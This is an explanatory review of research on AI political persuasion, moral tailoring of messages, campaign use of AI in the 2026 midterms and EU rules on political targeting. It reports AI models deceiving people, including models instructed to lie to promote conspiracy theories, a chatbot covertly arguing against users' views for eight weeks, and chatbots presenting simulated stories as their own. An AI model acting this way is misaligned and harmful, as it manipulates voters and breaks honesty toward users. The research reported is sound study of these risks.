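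| OpenAI's March 2025 version of GPT-4o instead of its August 2024 version | 3.50 | 8.6 | 41% |
| A conversation instead of a 200-word message (GPT-4.5) | 3.60 | 6.9 | 52% |

The figure for computing power is a projection from the trend across models. *Scaling language model size yields diminishing returns for single-message political persuasion*, a study of 200-word messages, also found that further increases in model size add less and less persuasive power. Its researchers thought personalization might work better in conversation than in single messages, but the 0.43-point gain from personalization was measured in conversations.

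The two versions of GPT-4o were probably about the same size, so the difference between them most likely comes from post-training, the further training that shapes how a model behaves. Hackenburg and colleagues also did their own post-training, using 56,283 conversations to train a "reward model" that predicts how much a reply will change someone's opinion. At each turn, the persuading model wrote at least 12 possible replies and sent the one with the highest predicted effect. This raised the effect of a small open model, Llama 3.1 8B, from about 6 to 9 points, making it at least as persuasive as the older GPT-4o. A model of that size can run on a laptop, so a campaign could do this without a large AI company's help.

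The gains in the table can't simply be added together, partly because several of the changes seem to work by getting the model to provide more content. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that the best combination of changes had an effect of 15.9 points on average, and 26.1 points among people who had disagreed at the start.

The large benefit from conversation conflicts with Argyle and colleagues' findings. Their model had less time to persuade people, since their conversations lasted at most a few minutes, while those in the *Levers* experiments averaged nine minutes.

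### Evidence that tailoring works

The best case for tailoring comes from an experiment in which data on people's reactions, rather than a writer's guess, determined which ad each person saw. *Microtargeting works, just not the way people think* (MIT News) describes how Tappin, Wittenberg and colleagues (2023) tested video ads for a US immigration bill and for universal basic income. They showed the ads to more than 23,000 people and used machine learning to learn which ads worked best on which people. They then showed more than 5,000 people an ad chosen for them in this way, the ad that had done best overall, or one picked at random.

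The targeted ads were up to 70 percent more effective than the best single ad. This is a demanding comparison, because a sensible campaign would otherwise use the best single ad. Choosing the ads in one round and testing them in another guards against mistaking lucky results for real ones. But the benefit differed a lot between the two policies and was smaller in a further experiment that imitated a less common kind of campaign.

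Once a message was tailored to one attribute, such as party, adding others, including ideology, age and moral values, brought no further benefit. A campaign that already knew each voter's party would therefore have gained nothing here by also tailoring to moral values.

Other evidence for tailoring is weaker. Simchon, Edwards and Lewandowsky (2024), in *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting*, studied openness to experience, the personality trait of seeking out new things. In four studies, people in Britain rated how persuasive they found ten political ads. They gave higher ratings to ads that suited their level of openness. The effect was small for real Facebook ads and smaller when AI did the tailoring. Each unit of mismatch lowered ratings by 0.07 to 0.08 for the real ads, 0.03 for ads rewritten by ChatGPT, and a statistically insignificant 0.01 for ads rewritten by GPT-3.

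Simchon and colleagues project that matching ads to personality would persuade an extra 2,490 people out of every 100,000. They count someone as persuaded if that person's rating of the ad passes the middle of a five-point scale, whether or not their vote changes. To justify using ratings, they cite a meta-analysis in which such ratings correlated at 0.41 with attitudes or intentions, which leaves more than 80 percent of the variation unexplained. The studies also compared better-matched ads with worse-matched ones, not with a good ad written for everybody.

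*On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) measured opinions before and after a debate. Each of 900 participants argued an assigned side of a question, such as whether students should wear school uniforms, against either another person or GPT-4. Some opponents received the participant's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation.

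The headline result was that the odds of ending up in greater agreement with the opponent were 81 percent higher with personalized GPT-4 than with a human who had no personal data. But this comparison mixes the effect of the model with the effect of the data. GPT-4 without personal data already raised the odds by 22 percent, although that difference was not statistically significant. The effects multiply:

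$$\underbrace{1.81}_{\text{personalized GPT-4}} \approx \underbrace{1.22}_{\text{GPT-4 alone}} \times \underbrace{1.49}_{\text{personal data}}$$

By these estimates, personal data accounts for most of the effect. Salvi and colleagues originally reported that this advantage over ordinary GPT-4 was statistically significant (p = 0.04). In September 2026, they published an *Author Correction* that fixed a calculation error and changed the p-value to 0.07. The evidence was weak even before the correction. With only 150 debates in each of the two GPT-4 groups, the confidence interval runs from 3 percent lower odds to 128 percent higher.

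*Prosocial Persuasion at Scale* (2026) found similarly mixed results for charity appeals. Personalized appeals raised more money than generic ones in only one of its two studies. In both, appeals personalized for a different kind of person than the recipient did worse than generic ones, as in the city's recycling example. The researchers think personalization worked in the one study because the people who created the messages and those who received them were more alike than in the other.

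Personalization may also reduce trust. *LLM-Generated Ads* (2025) cites research in which people often didn't notice personalized ads in a chatbot's answers, but once they learned about the ads, they found them intrusive and trusted the chatbot less.

*A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) could not determine how much tailoring adds to AI's persuasive power by pooling results, because only one of the studies it reviewed explicitly used personalization.

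### Why the results disagree

The studies differ in what they knew about people, what they compared tailoring with and what they measured.

| Study | Personal data | Comparison | Outcome | Benefit of tailoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hackenburg and Margetts | Demographics and politics | Generic message | Opinion | −1.4 points (not significant) |
| Argyle and colleagues | Traits and beliefs | Generic message | Opinion | No clear benefit |
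| Hackenburg and colleagues (*Levers*) | Opinions, reasons, demographics | Conversation without the data | Opinion | 0.43 points |
| Tappin and colleagues | One to four traits, plus other people's reactions to the ads | Best single ad | Policy support | Up to 70% |
| Salvi and colleagues | Six demographic facts | GPT-4 without the data | Opinion | 49% higher odds (not significant) |
| Simchon and colleagues | Openness | Less well-matched ad | Rating of the ad | Small |
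| *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale* | Recipient's characteristics | Generic appeal | Donations | In one of two studies |

Ratings of persuasiveness can overstate the benefit of tailoring, and *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) treats perceived persuasiveness and attitude change as separate outcomes. It cites experiments on charitable giving in which a chatbot's emotional language and personality affected trust and empathy but had no consistent effect on donations. The use of ratings can't explain all the disagreement among studies, though, because Tappin and colleagues measured support for policies and still found a large benefit from tailoring.

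The amount of personal data doesn't explain it either, because the models in the *Levers* experiments had more data than GPT-4 had in the debates. Tappin and colleagues had the advantage of knowing how thousands of similar people had reacted to the same ads, while a language model usually has to guess what will work on, say, a 60-year-old conservative. Such knowledge is hard to get outside an experiment. David Rand, one of the researchers, points out that a company can see whether someone bought its product and improve its targeting, but a campaign rarely finds out how a voter's opinion changed.

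The quality of the generic message may explain much of the rest. Salvi and colleagues told GPT-4 to write only one or two sentences at each stage of the debate. A model with so little space can make perhaps one argument, so it matters a lot whether that argument suits the listener. In a nine-minute conversation, a model can make so many arguments that at least one will probably appeal to almost anyone. If this is right, tailoring should help most with slogans, short ads and text messages. Researchers could test this by varying both message length and the use of personal data in one experiment.

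Real campaigns may not have a strong generic message. Stafford, in *Our intuitions about political advertising are poor*, suspects that young, highly political campaign staff mistake what persuades them for what persuades less political voters. Such a campaign could gain a lot by testing its ads and sending the best one to everyone. An analysis of climate messages for the LSE Impact Blog (2025) also concludes that broad appeals can shift opinion when everyone sees the same message.

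### What gives AI its advantage over expert humans

Personal data adds little to the persuasive power of AI, yet models have become more persuasive than professional persuaders. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four preregistered experiments with 6,923 people, who chatted by text without being told whether their partner was human. The first three experiments were about British policy issues and used models such as GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The researchers instructed the models to provide information, the approach that had worked best in the *Levers* experiments.

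| Human persuaders | Their effect (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Random online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |

The debaters included four world champions. They chose the issues, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. AI's lead over them was still about ten times as large as the benefit of personal data in the *Levers* experiments. Later, 43 of them returned for about eight hours of coaching with a tool that showed what the AI would have said in their place. They improved by 1 point, which was not statistically significant.

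The researchers attribute AI's advantage to the amount of information it can deliver. A debater's average reply was 54 words long and took 95 seconds, while a model wrote 294 words in less than a second. When the researchers made the models reply at human speed and length, the number of checkable factual claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12, and the models' lead over the coached debaters disappeared.

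This restriction was randomly assigned, so speed and length clearly matter. The role of facts is less certain because nobody randomized the number of claims by itself, although the average number of claims accounted for 89 percent of the variation in persuasive effect across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders. People who talked to the restricted models also felt less understood and enjoyed the conversation less, but these ratings fell only about half as much as ratings of how strong the arguments were and how much people had learned.

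Appealing to people's values didn't help the human persuaders catch up. In 71 percent of human conversations, the persuaders said they had relied more on stories, their partner's values or attentive listening than on facts. These conversations were no more persuasive than the fact-based ones. This isn't a randomized test of moral appeals, because the persuaders chose their own approach. But it fits the *Levers* experiments, where moral reframing also did poorly.

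In the fourth experiment, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Claude Opus 4.6, told to explain what donations achieve in practice, raised the average donation by 21 pence, compared with 7 pence for canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years.

Most of the persuasion had faded when Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again in September 2026, typically ten months after the conversations about policy. AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to a statistically insignificant 0.4. Neither had a detectable effect on a new donation decision about four and a half months later. The participants were also paid to chat with strangers, and a friend or a trusted doctor might do better than the experts.

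### Persuasive models make more false claims

If models persuade by presenting many facts, it matters whether those facts are true. In the *Levers* experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues used a version of GPT-4o with web search to rate the accuracy of 466,769 claims on a scale from 0 to 100. Its ratings agreed well with those of professional fact-checkers on a sample of the claims. The researchers counted a claim as accurate if it scored above 50, and 81 percent of the claims did.

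Accuracy fell in many of the conditions that made models more persuasive. When the researchers told the newer GPT-4o to rely on facts and evidence, 62 percent of its claims were accurate, compared with 78 percent under other instructions. GPT-4.5's accuracy fell from 70 to 56 percent in one experiment and from 82 to 72 percent in another. The newer GPT-4o was also about 13 percentage points less accurate than the older, less persuasive version. Picking replies with a reward model lowered the open models' accuracy by only 2 points.

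The most persuasive combination of settings produced an average of 22.5 claims per conversation, of which 30 percent were inaccurate. The average across all conditions was 5.6 claims, with 16 percent inaccurate. So a person talking to the most persuasive AI would hear about seven false or misleading claims instead of one, but also about sixteen accurate ones instead of five.

False claims seem to be a side effect of saying more, not the reason these models persuade. When Hackenburg and colleagues told a model to make up information, it made slightly more inaccurate claims but did not become more persuasive. Training a model to imitate successful conversations made it about 5 points more accurate without significantly changing its persuasiveness. A developer may therefore be able to improve accuracy without giving up much persuasive power.

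Audiences give persuaders little reason to be accurate. In the experiments with expert humans, people were hardly more likely to feel that their partner had lied or made things up when more of the partner's claims were false. They also felt they had learned as much from inaccurate claims as from accurate ones. Some models were more accurate than the human persuaders and others were far less accurate, so how accurate the claims people hear are depends heavily on which model a campaign chooses.

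## When automated tailoring becomes political manipulation, and how large the risk is

A chatbot that persuades people with false claims is manipulating them by almost any definition. Moral tailoring is a harder case, because every sentence of a tailored message can be true. The recycling message about keeping the land pure states a fact about rivers and gives a reason that many people accept. Its readers may be bothered that someone used a file about them to choose that reason.

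### Three accounts of manipulation

Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, distinguishes persuasion, which gives people reasons they can inspect and reject, from manipulation, which uses deception to bypass that process. Most people would draw the same distinction. But a guilt trip can be manipulative without containing a lie, so philosophers have looked for a definition of manipulation that covers more than deception.

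Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum argue that manipulation is hidden influence that exploits a weakness in how someone makes decisions. Robert Noggle argues that it is an attempt to give someone a belief, desire or emotion that the manipulator considers faulty, so a person who honestly passes on a falsehood is mistaken but not manipulative. Michael Klenk thinks manipulators are above all careless, because they use whatever works without minding whether it helps the other person see the reasons for a choice.

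All of these accounts allow a sincere appeal to shared values. Suppose a canvasser thinks that dirtying a river is a kind of desecration and says so to Ruth, the retired nurse. The canvasser may leave out other reasons for recycling because they would bore Ruth, but people choose among their reasons like this all the time.

An insincere appeal is harder to classify. Suppose a consultant considers talk of purity superstitious but writes the purity message because conservatives like it. If the consultant thinks purity is a good reason for someone with Ruth's values, Noggle could see the message as translation. But if the consultant thinks nobody should judge a policy by disgust, the message is an attempt to make Ruth reason badly, which makes it manipulation even if it is entirely true. A liberal who sends conservatives the article about unclean, infected, uninsured Americans, but would be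 ashamed to show it to other liberals, is probably manipulating those conservatives in this sense.

A simpler problem is that chatbots can deceive people about themselves. The one that Crabtree and colleagues tested could tell simulated personal stories and spoke as if it shared people's values. Whether a model can hold values is debatable, but it hasn't lived through the events in its stories, so presenting them as its own memories is deceptive.

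A persuader can also hide the attempt itself. One test for such cases is whether the persuasion would still work if people knew about it. Conversations that supply evidence seem to pass. In *Just the Facts* (2026), an AI reduced belief in conspiracy theories by 9 points among people who knew it would try to persuade them, compared with about 11 under the standard instructions. The difference was not statistically credible, although the data are also consistent with disclosure reducing the effect by up to 6 points. In *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025), a chatbot arguing for immigrants' access to cheaper college tuition was equally persuasive whether it called itself an AI or a human. Neither experiment told people that an argument had been tailored to their moral profile, so a tailored appeal might still fail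 the test.

Contradictory appeals are the worst case. The city can tell Ruth that recycling keeps the land pure and tell her neighbor that it saves birds, and neither would feel cheated if they read the other's letter. But if a candidate tells one group that a bill will reduce immigration and another that it will increase it, at least one group is hearing something false. Only someone who sees both messages can catch the contradiction, which is unlikely when each message is private and written for one person. A campaign that wants to avoid manipulating voters could ask whether it would be content for every voter to read every version.

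### In defense of reframing

Moral reframing can also be a way of taking opponents seriously. To do it sincerely, a liberal has to find out what conservatives care about and look for something in it to endorse. When Feinberg and Willer asked liberals to write to conservatives, about a third attacked the conservatives' values. An argument that appeals to loyalty at least gives conservatives a reason to consider, so on Klenk's account it is less manipulative than such an attack.

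Tailored conversations can also serve good ends. In two experiments, chatbots made people warmer toward transgender people and less prejudiced toward undocumented immigrants, at least briefly. Neither experiment showed that matching arguments to people's moral values caused the change.

Believing that an AI wrote a message may also make people more receptive to it. Walsh (2025), in *AI Writes Persuasive Political Messages. Could They Change Your Mind?*, describes four experiments by Louise Lu, Zakary Tormala and Adam Duhachek in which everyone read the same arguments against their own position. People who thought an AI had written the arguments were more open to them, more willing to share them and less hostile toward the other side. Tormala attributes this partly to a belief that AI "has no persuasive intent". That belief is false when a campaign runs the chatbot, so a manipulator could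 exploit the same trust that could calm a dispute.

The defense therefore covers sincere uses of the technique. It doesn't show that campaigns will use it sincerely, and a model can produce sincere and insincere messages equally fast.

### Five premises of the risk argument

The argument that automated tailoring threatens elections depends on five premises: persuaders can get profiles of voters, and the messages are cheap, have real effects, reach many people, and are hard for outsiders to see.

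Rough profiles are easy to get. Scientific American describes a study of 58,000 volunteers in which a model predicted traits such as political affiliation from an average of 170 Facebook likes per person. In later experiments with over 3.5 million people, ads matched to psychological profiles drew 40 percent more clicks and 50 percent more purchases than mismatched or unpersonalized ones. But these results are about shopping, and they don't show that anyone can work out which moral foundation a particular voter ranks highest. A campaign may not need to guess, though, because chatbots that text voters can record what each of them cares about.

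Messages are certainly cheap. In Chen and colleagues' experiments, running the model cost about 5 cents per conversation.

Chatbots do persuade people, at least in conversation. In 2025, Chen and colleagues found that chatbots were about as persuasive as campaign ads. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) tested seven newer models in experiments with 19,145 people and found them more persuasive than the ads. Conversations with chatbots can also change how people feel about candidates in real elections. *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, a commentary on such experiments, notes that the chatbots had more success with people who opposed a candidate than in mobilizing the candidate's supporters.

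AI models can also persuade people by deceiving them. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had 3,996 Americans talk with AI models about a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. The researchers told the models to argue for or against the theory and allowed them to lie. The models could raise belief substantially as well as lower it, and arguing against the theory was not consistently more persuasive than arguing for it. People whom a model had misled reported more trust in AI than people whom it had corrected.

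In these experiments, a later correction undid the damage, and models were much less effective at promoting conspiracies when the researchers told them to make only accurate claims. GPT-5.2 almost always refused to promote them.

### From opinions to actions

A campaign needs people to vote, donate or volunteer, and a change of opinion may not lead to any of these. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (April 2026) reported two preregistered experiments with 14,779 British adults. The experiments tested whether models including GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4.6 could get people to sign one of eight real petitions, on topics such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. Signing took some effort, because people had to go to a separate website, enter their name and email address, and agree to receive updates from the organization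 behind the petition.

A conversation of about seven minutes raised the share of people who signed the petition by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second, compared with a nonpolitical chat. In the first experiment, people also gave the petition's sponsor 8 pence more from a bonus.

Different strategies were best at changing opinions and at getting signatures. The second experiment compared eight strategies, none of which was moral reframing. Instructing the model to give information about the issue was among the best at increasing support for a petition but the worst at getting signatures, at 16.2 points. The best for signatures, at 23.7 points, let the model combine all the techniques, including emotional appeals, making people anticipate regret and building up from small commitments. Several of these techniques apply pressure without adding reasons, so on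 Klenk's account they come closer to manipulation. A campaign that wants signatures therefore has some incentive to go beyond informing people, though even plain information worked well.

Hackenburg and colleagues also found no correlation between a strategy's effect on opinions and its effect on signatures, but the two could still be related. With only eight strategies, the observed correlation of 0.18 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.8. The effects on signing also differed so little between strategies that any relationship would be hard to detect.

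The models changed opinions mainly among people who didn't already support a petition, but most of the signatures they produced came from people who did. A campaign could therefore gain more from a chatbot by using it on existing supporters, who don't need the message reframed. But signing a petition is a small act, and the researchers had paid all the participants to have the conversation.

### Eight weeks of covert argument

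An AI company, or someone who had tampered with its model, could slip political arguments into conversations that users start themselves, so they wouldn't need to pay people to talk. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested this in a preregistered field experiment with 3,160 people.

Some participants used a custom chatbot that covertly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up. A second group used an unmodified chatbot, and a third used the unmodified chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation. Eight weeks of covert argument moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, or about 1 percentage point on a question with two possible answers. The single open conversation moved them by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 percentage points.

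The covert chatbot may have had few chances to argue, since people mostly ask chatbots about other things, or it may have had many chances and persuaded hardly anyone. Comparing the groups can't show which explanation is right, but either would limit a real attempt at manipulation in the same way. Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger, because a chatbot can't force its users into an openly persuasive conversation.

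The result covers one kind of policy and a chatbot that waited for the topic to arise. A chatbot that steered conversations toward politics might have a larger effect, although users might also notice the steering. A 1-point effect is small for each person, but if 50 million adults used such a chatbot and the estimate is right, about 500,000 of them would change sides on the policy. The estimate is shaky, however, because if the three groups were of similar size, each had about 1,050 people, and chance alone could easily produce a difference this small.

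### How many people a campaign could move

A campaign that doesn't own a popular chatbot has to reach people some other way, such as by text message. The number of people it moves is roughly

$$\text{people moved} = N \times c \times e \times p$$

where *N* is the number of people it contacts, *c* the share who have a real conversation, *e* the share of those whose position changes right away, and *p* the share of that change that lasts.

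The estimates for *c* come from the 2026 US midterms. NPR's *Getting campaign text messages ahead of midterms?* (2026) quotes Marty Santalucia of Vector Political, a company that sells AI texting, as saying that 5 to 10 percent of people respond and that 10 to 20 percent of those exchange ten or more texts. Tadepalli's *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (2026) cites a CBS News report that only 1.7 percent of the voters one campaign targeted responded, and that 10 to 20 percent of those stayed engaged for an hour or more.

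For *e*, the high assumption is the 21 points from Velez and colleagues' open conversation. The low assumption is 1.8 points, which is 14 percent of the roughly 13 points that Chen and colleagues measured for the tuition policy. The 14 percent is the median answer from 12 experts whom Chen and colleagues had asked how much of a video ad's effect in a survey would remain in real life.

Estimates of *p* depend on the delay. In the *Levers* experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues found that 36 to 42 percent of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. In the experiments with expert human persuaders, about 15 percent of the AI's effect remained, typically after ten months.

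| | Low assumption | High assumption |
|---|---|---|
| People who get a text | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Share who reply | 1.7% | 10% |
| Share of those who stay in the conversation | 10% | 20% |
| Conversations | 1,700 | 20,000 |
| Share whose position changes right away | 1.8% | 21% |
| Share of the change that lasts | 15% | 42% |
| People moved | about 5 | about 1,800 |

The high figure, 1,800 people, is 0.18 percent of those contacted, which could matter in a very close race if the other side did nothing similar. The low figure would matter in almost no race. Moral tailoring would account for little of either figure. If it contributed about 5 percent of the effect, as personal data did in the *Levers* experiments, that would be about 90 of the 1,800 people.

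The numbers are rough, because they combine results from different policies, countries and scales. Changing someone's view of a policy also doesn't necessarily change their vote. But an independent estimate falls within the same range. Chen and colleagues ran ads through Meta, Facebook's parent company, that offered people a dollar to talk to a chatbot. Of the 8,253 people who saw the ad, 73 made at least two statements to the chatbot. At that rate, showing the ad to 130 million American adults would produce about 1.1 million conversations. With a lasting effect of 5 points, 57,000 people would change their position on the policy, which the researchers count as "votes". For the same 130 million people, the assumptions in the table give about 600 to 230,000.

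Chen and colleagues also estimated that persuading one person costs $48 to $74 with a chatbot, depending on how they recruited people, and $100 with video ads. The two estimates use very different assumptions. The researchers assumed that the chatbot would be as effective in real life as in the survey, but that the ads would keep only 1 percent of their effect, the lowest figure any of the experts gave. With the experts' median figure of 14 percent, the ads would cost about $7 per person. If the chatbot also kept only 14 percent of its effect, it would cost roughly $340 to $530. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their assumptions favor the chatbot. They used them to set a bound and still concluded that chatbots were not a substantially greater threat than existing methods.

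### Why attention matters more than skill

By the table's figures, even a chatbot that permanently converted everyone who talked to it would convert only 1,700 to 20,000 people out of a million, because at least 98 percent would delete the text or otherwise never have the conversation.

When Chen and colleagues advertised without offering a reward, each conversation cost $3.68. All but 5 cents of that went to getting someone to start it, so a model that cost nothing to run would have saved at most 5 cents per conversation.

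The essay *For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness* argues that some posts reach tens or hundreds of times as many people as a typical post, but hardly any message is tens of times as persuasive as a typical one. So an ordinary message with a huge audience usually changes more minds than a brilliant one with an ordinary audience. For example, a message that persuades 1 percent of a million viewers changes 10,000 minds, while one that persuades 5 percent of 20,000 viewers changes 1,000.

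Survey experiments don't reveal this problem because researchers pay participants for their attention. *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach* (Jungherr and Rauchfleisch, 2026) points out that such studies also don't consider whether people see AI outreach as legitimate, which could affect whether they answer a campaign's chatbot.

Moral language might help messages reach more people, even if tailoring adds little to persuasion. Yuan and Chang (2025), in *Motivation, Attention, and Visual Platform Design*, cite research on political tweets in which each additional moral-emotional word was associated with a 20 percent higher chance of a retweet. Their own study covers about 2 million TikTok videos and 1.1 million Instagram posts from the 2024 US election. On TikTok, moralized posts about abortion and immigration spread widely, although they were less common than posts about the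 economy. Both findings are correlations, and topics that people already care about may attract both moral words and viewers. But if moral wording helps messages spread, its main value to a propagandist could be a larger audience.

Attention may also become less scarce, because more people are using chatbots and some ask them about politics. Whoever controls a popular chatbot can already reach many people, so for them the 1-point result from the covert experiment is the more relevant estimate.

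### What campaigns and propagandists have done

Campaigns used AI on a large scale in the 2026 midterms, mostly to make ads. The Wesleyan Media Project's *GOP Lead in Senate Spending Narrows* (2026) counted $137 million spent on AI-generated ads by mid-October. *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms* (Deck, 2026) reported a final figure of at least $187 million, more than 3,000 times the amount in the 2024 election cycle. About 90 percent of the ads came from Republican-affiliated groups.

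These AI-generated ads had little to do with moral tailoring. Walker (2026) reports in *More Than $137 Million Has Been Spent on AI-Generated Political Ads* that the vast majority came from Republican campaigns and showed their Democratic opponents in fictional scenes. The main worry about such videos is that viewers will think they are real. More than 70 percent of AI campaign videos did not disclose that they contained AI material, according to Rogelberg (2026) in *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads*.

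Text conversations are closer to what people fear. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* describes chatbots that hold thousands of conversations a day, record what voters care about and in some cases try to change their minds. Ace Parsi, a Democrat running in West Virginia, used one, though he calls himself "personally pretty against AI". Santalucia told NPR in July that his company had sent 2.5 million texts that year and held 20,000 to 30,000 conversations. That is about one conversation per hundred texts, close to the rate Chen and colleagues got from their ad.

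This kind of outreach is much harder to study than a television ad, which anyone can check, because the copies of a text conversation are on the voter's phone and with the campaign. NPR struggled to establish how many campaigns used it, and vendors said their clients were reluctant to go public. The premise that automated persuasion is hard to see therefore holds best for private, one-to-one conversations, which could also be tailored most closely.

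It's also hard to tell how far campaigns already match moral language to their audiences. In *Iterative Topic Taxonomy Induction with LLMs*, Brady and Islam (2025) collected 8,047 political ads that ran on Facebook and Instagram in October 2024 and used an LLM to label them by moral foundation. Some of the ads plainly appeal to group loyalty, such as one promising that a Senate candidate would always fight for "Montana Values". But the model had to assign a foundation to every group of similar ads, even those that simply asked people to vote by November 5. And as Brady and Islam point out, Meta's data show who saw an ad, not whom the campaign was targeting. Such a study can show that moral appeals were common and who received them, but not whether anyone chose them to suit a voter's moral profile or whether they worked.

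Foreign propagandists use AI too. The UK AI Security Institute's *What have we learnt about how AI systems can influence people?* (December 2026) lists reports of extremists using AI to expand recruitment and of influence operations using it to produce content quickly in many languages. The institute adds that these examples don't show how effective the influence is.

The limited evidence on effectiveness suggests that many of these operations fail. Since 2024, OpenAI has published reports on operations that used ChatGPT and were run from countries including Russia, China and Iran. According to Tadepalli, none of the five in the first report scored above 2 on a six-point scale of how far an operation spreads, meaning none gained a real audience. Many faked engagement by having ChatGPT write replies to their own posts. But the first report is old, and investigators can describe only the operations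 they catch, which may be the clumsier ones. Tadepalli also cites a Midas Project investigation that found hundreds of fake accounts arguing that Nvidia should be allowed to sell chips to China. He doubts that the accounts changed anyone's mind, but nobody measured their effect.

### Willer's warning and the 2026 midterms

A year before the midterms, Willer told Walsh that foreign or domestic actors might use artificial agents to flood social media and drive Americans further apart. He was worried because AI-written messages in his team's experiments had the strongest effects on people who already agreed with them, so such messages could push both sides further toward the extremes. The effects were small, however, and he did not expect them to "destabilize society" or predict that AI would swing the midterms.

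Part of what he described did happen. Campaigns spent heavily on AI attack ads, and there were networks of fake accounts, but there is no good evidence that any of it changed the outcome. Tadepalli argues that if AI ads had worked, Republicans should have done better than their polls, but the polls underestimated Democrats by about four points in key races. He adds that campaigns themselves acknowledged the ads weren't very effective.

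The polling argument is weaker than it looks. October polls would already have counted voters whom an ad persuaded in September, so only a very late effect would show up as a polling error. Polls also miss for many other reasons, such as pollsters misjudging who will vote. Republicans might also have lost by more without the ads. A four-point miss in the other direction makes a huge late effect unlikely, but it could easily hide an effect of half a point.

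Election results also can't test Willer's main concern, because a flood of hostile posts could divide people further without helping either party. More direct evidence comes from *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes*, an experiment in which models talked with people about issues such as housing and immigration to either strengthen or weaken their views. The conversations made people less confident in their opinions for up to 21 days, but the researchers found no evidence that a model could make them more confident. This counts against the idea that chatbots will harden people's positions, but it is less relevant to social media, where people mostly see short posts from their own side. It also conflicts with Willer's finding that written messages strengthened existing support.

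A campaign could measure its chatbot's effect fairly easily by leaving a random tenth of its voters out of the texting, surveying everyone after the election, and comparing the two groups. The figures that vendors gave out in 2026, reply rates and conversation counts, show only that some people answered.

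## Laws, company rules and other safeguards

Safeguards against morally tailored political messages can apply when a persuader collects a voter's profile, when a model writes the message, when someone delivers it, or when the voter reads it. European lawmakers have regulated profiles, models and delivery. American lawmakers have concentrated on fake voices and images, which leaves truthful text tailored to one voter's values largely unregulated.

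### What a European campaign may do with a profile

The main limits on using moral profiles come from the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/900 on the transparency and targeting of political advertising* (2024). According to the European Commission, the EU's executive, it has applied in full since October 10, 2025. It covers messages from political actors and messages meant to influence a vote or a law, whether a campaign pays for them or makes them in-house. If Ruth, the retired nurse, lived in the EU, the regulation normally wouldn't cover a letter from her city about sorting plastic, because official information isn't political advertising. A party that asked her to support a new recycling law would have to comply.

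A party that uses personal data to decide who sees an online political ad must meet all of these conditions:

- It collected the data from the person directly, so it can't buy a profile from a data broker.
- The person explicitly agreed to this use, separately from any other consent.
- It doesn't profile people using sensitive data, such as political opinions or religious or philosophical beliefs.

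Sensitive profiling is banned even with consent. For other targeting, a campaign needs consent even when the data are public, so it couldn't work out Ruth's values from her public Facebook posts and use them to target her without her consent.

Whether a moral profile counts as sensitive is unsettled. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, lists beliefs and opinions as sensitive, but not moral values. EU lawmakers added that sorting people by belief counts even if the campaign infers the belief from ordinary data, gets it wrong or gives the category another name. So a party can't avoid the ban by labeling religious conservatives "high purity".

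The Moral Foundations Questionnaire strengthens the case for treating moral profiles as sensitive data. For one purity item, respondents rate how much it matters whether someone acted in a way that God would approve of, and authority and purity scores tend to correlate with ideology. But a care score reveals little about anyone's politics, and if every ethical preference counted as a philosophical belief, a note that a voter likes animals would be sensitive too. The ban most plausibly covers a profile of all five foundations, but it may not cover a note about one concern.

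Regulators haven't yet settled how to distinguish permissible personalization from prohibited profiling. In March 2026 the EDPB (2026), the board that brings together Europe's privacy authorities, was preparing guidance and asking advertisers how they tell the two apart. The Digital Services Act (DSA) raises the same question for platforms because it bans them from presenting ads using profiling based on sensitive data. The EDPB's *Guidelines 3/2025 on the interplay between the DSA and the GDPR* (2026) explain that this ban applies even when the GDPR would allow platforms to process the data.

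The regulation fits chatbots less well than ads. It covers techniques that use personal data to address an ad to particular people, and a chatbot that greets everyone the same way and then adapts to their replies may not be doing that. But the European Union exempts party newsletters only if the party doesn't use personal data to select "the recipients and the messages they receive", which suggests that lawmakers cared about how messages are chosen as well as who receives them.

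Campaigns that target people must also disclose which groups they targeted, what kinds of data they used and whether AI helped to target or deliver the ad. This rule doesn't cover AI that only wrote the text. The regulation also provides for a public archive that keeps online political ads for seven years after they last ran. A journalist could use it to check whether a candidate made contradictory promises to different groups. However, the labeling and archive rules apply to advertising services, so the archive would not include messages that a party writes and sends itself.

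### The platforms' response

Meta stopped carrying political, electoral and social issue ads in the EU on October 6, 2025, four days before the EU's political advertising rules applied in full. Meta blamed "unworkable requirements" and legal uncertainty in *Ending Political, Electoral and Social Issue Advertising in the EU* (2025). Google also stopped carrying political ads in the EU. As a result, parties could no longer run even untargeted ads on these platforms, although the law allows them.

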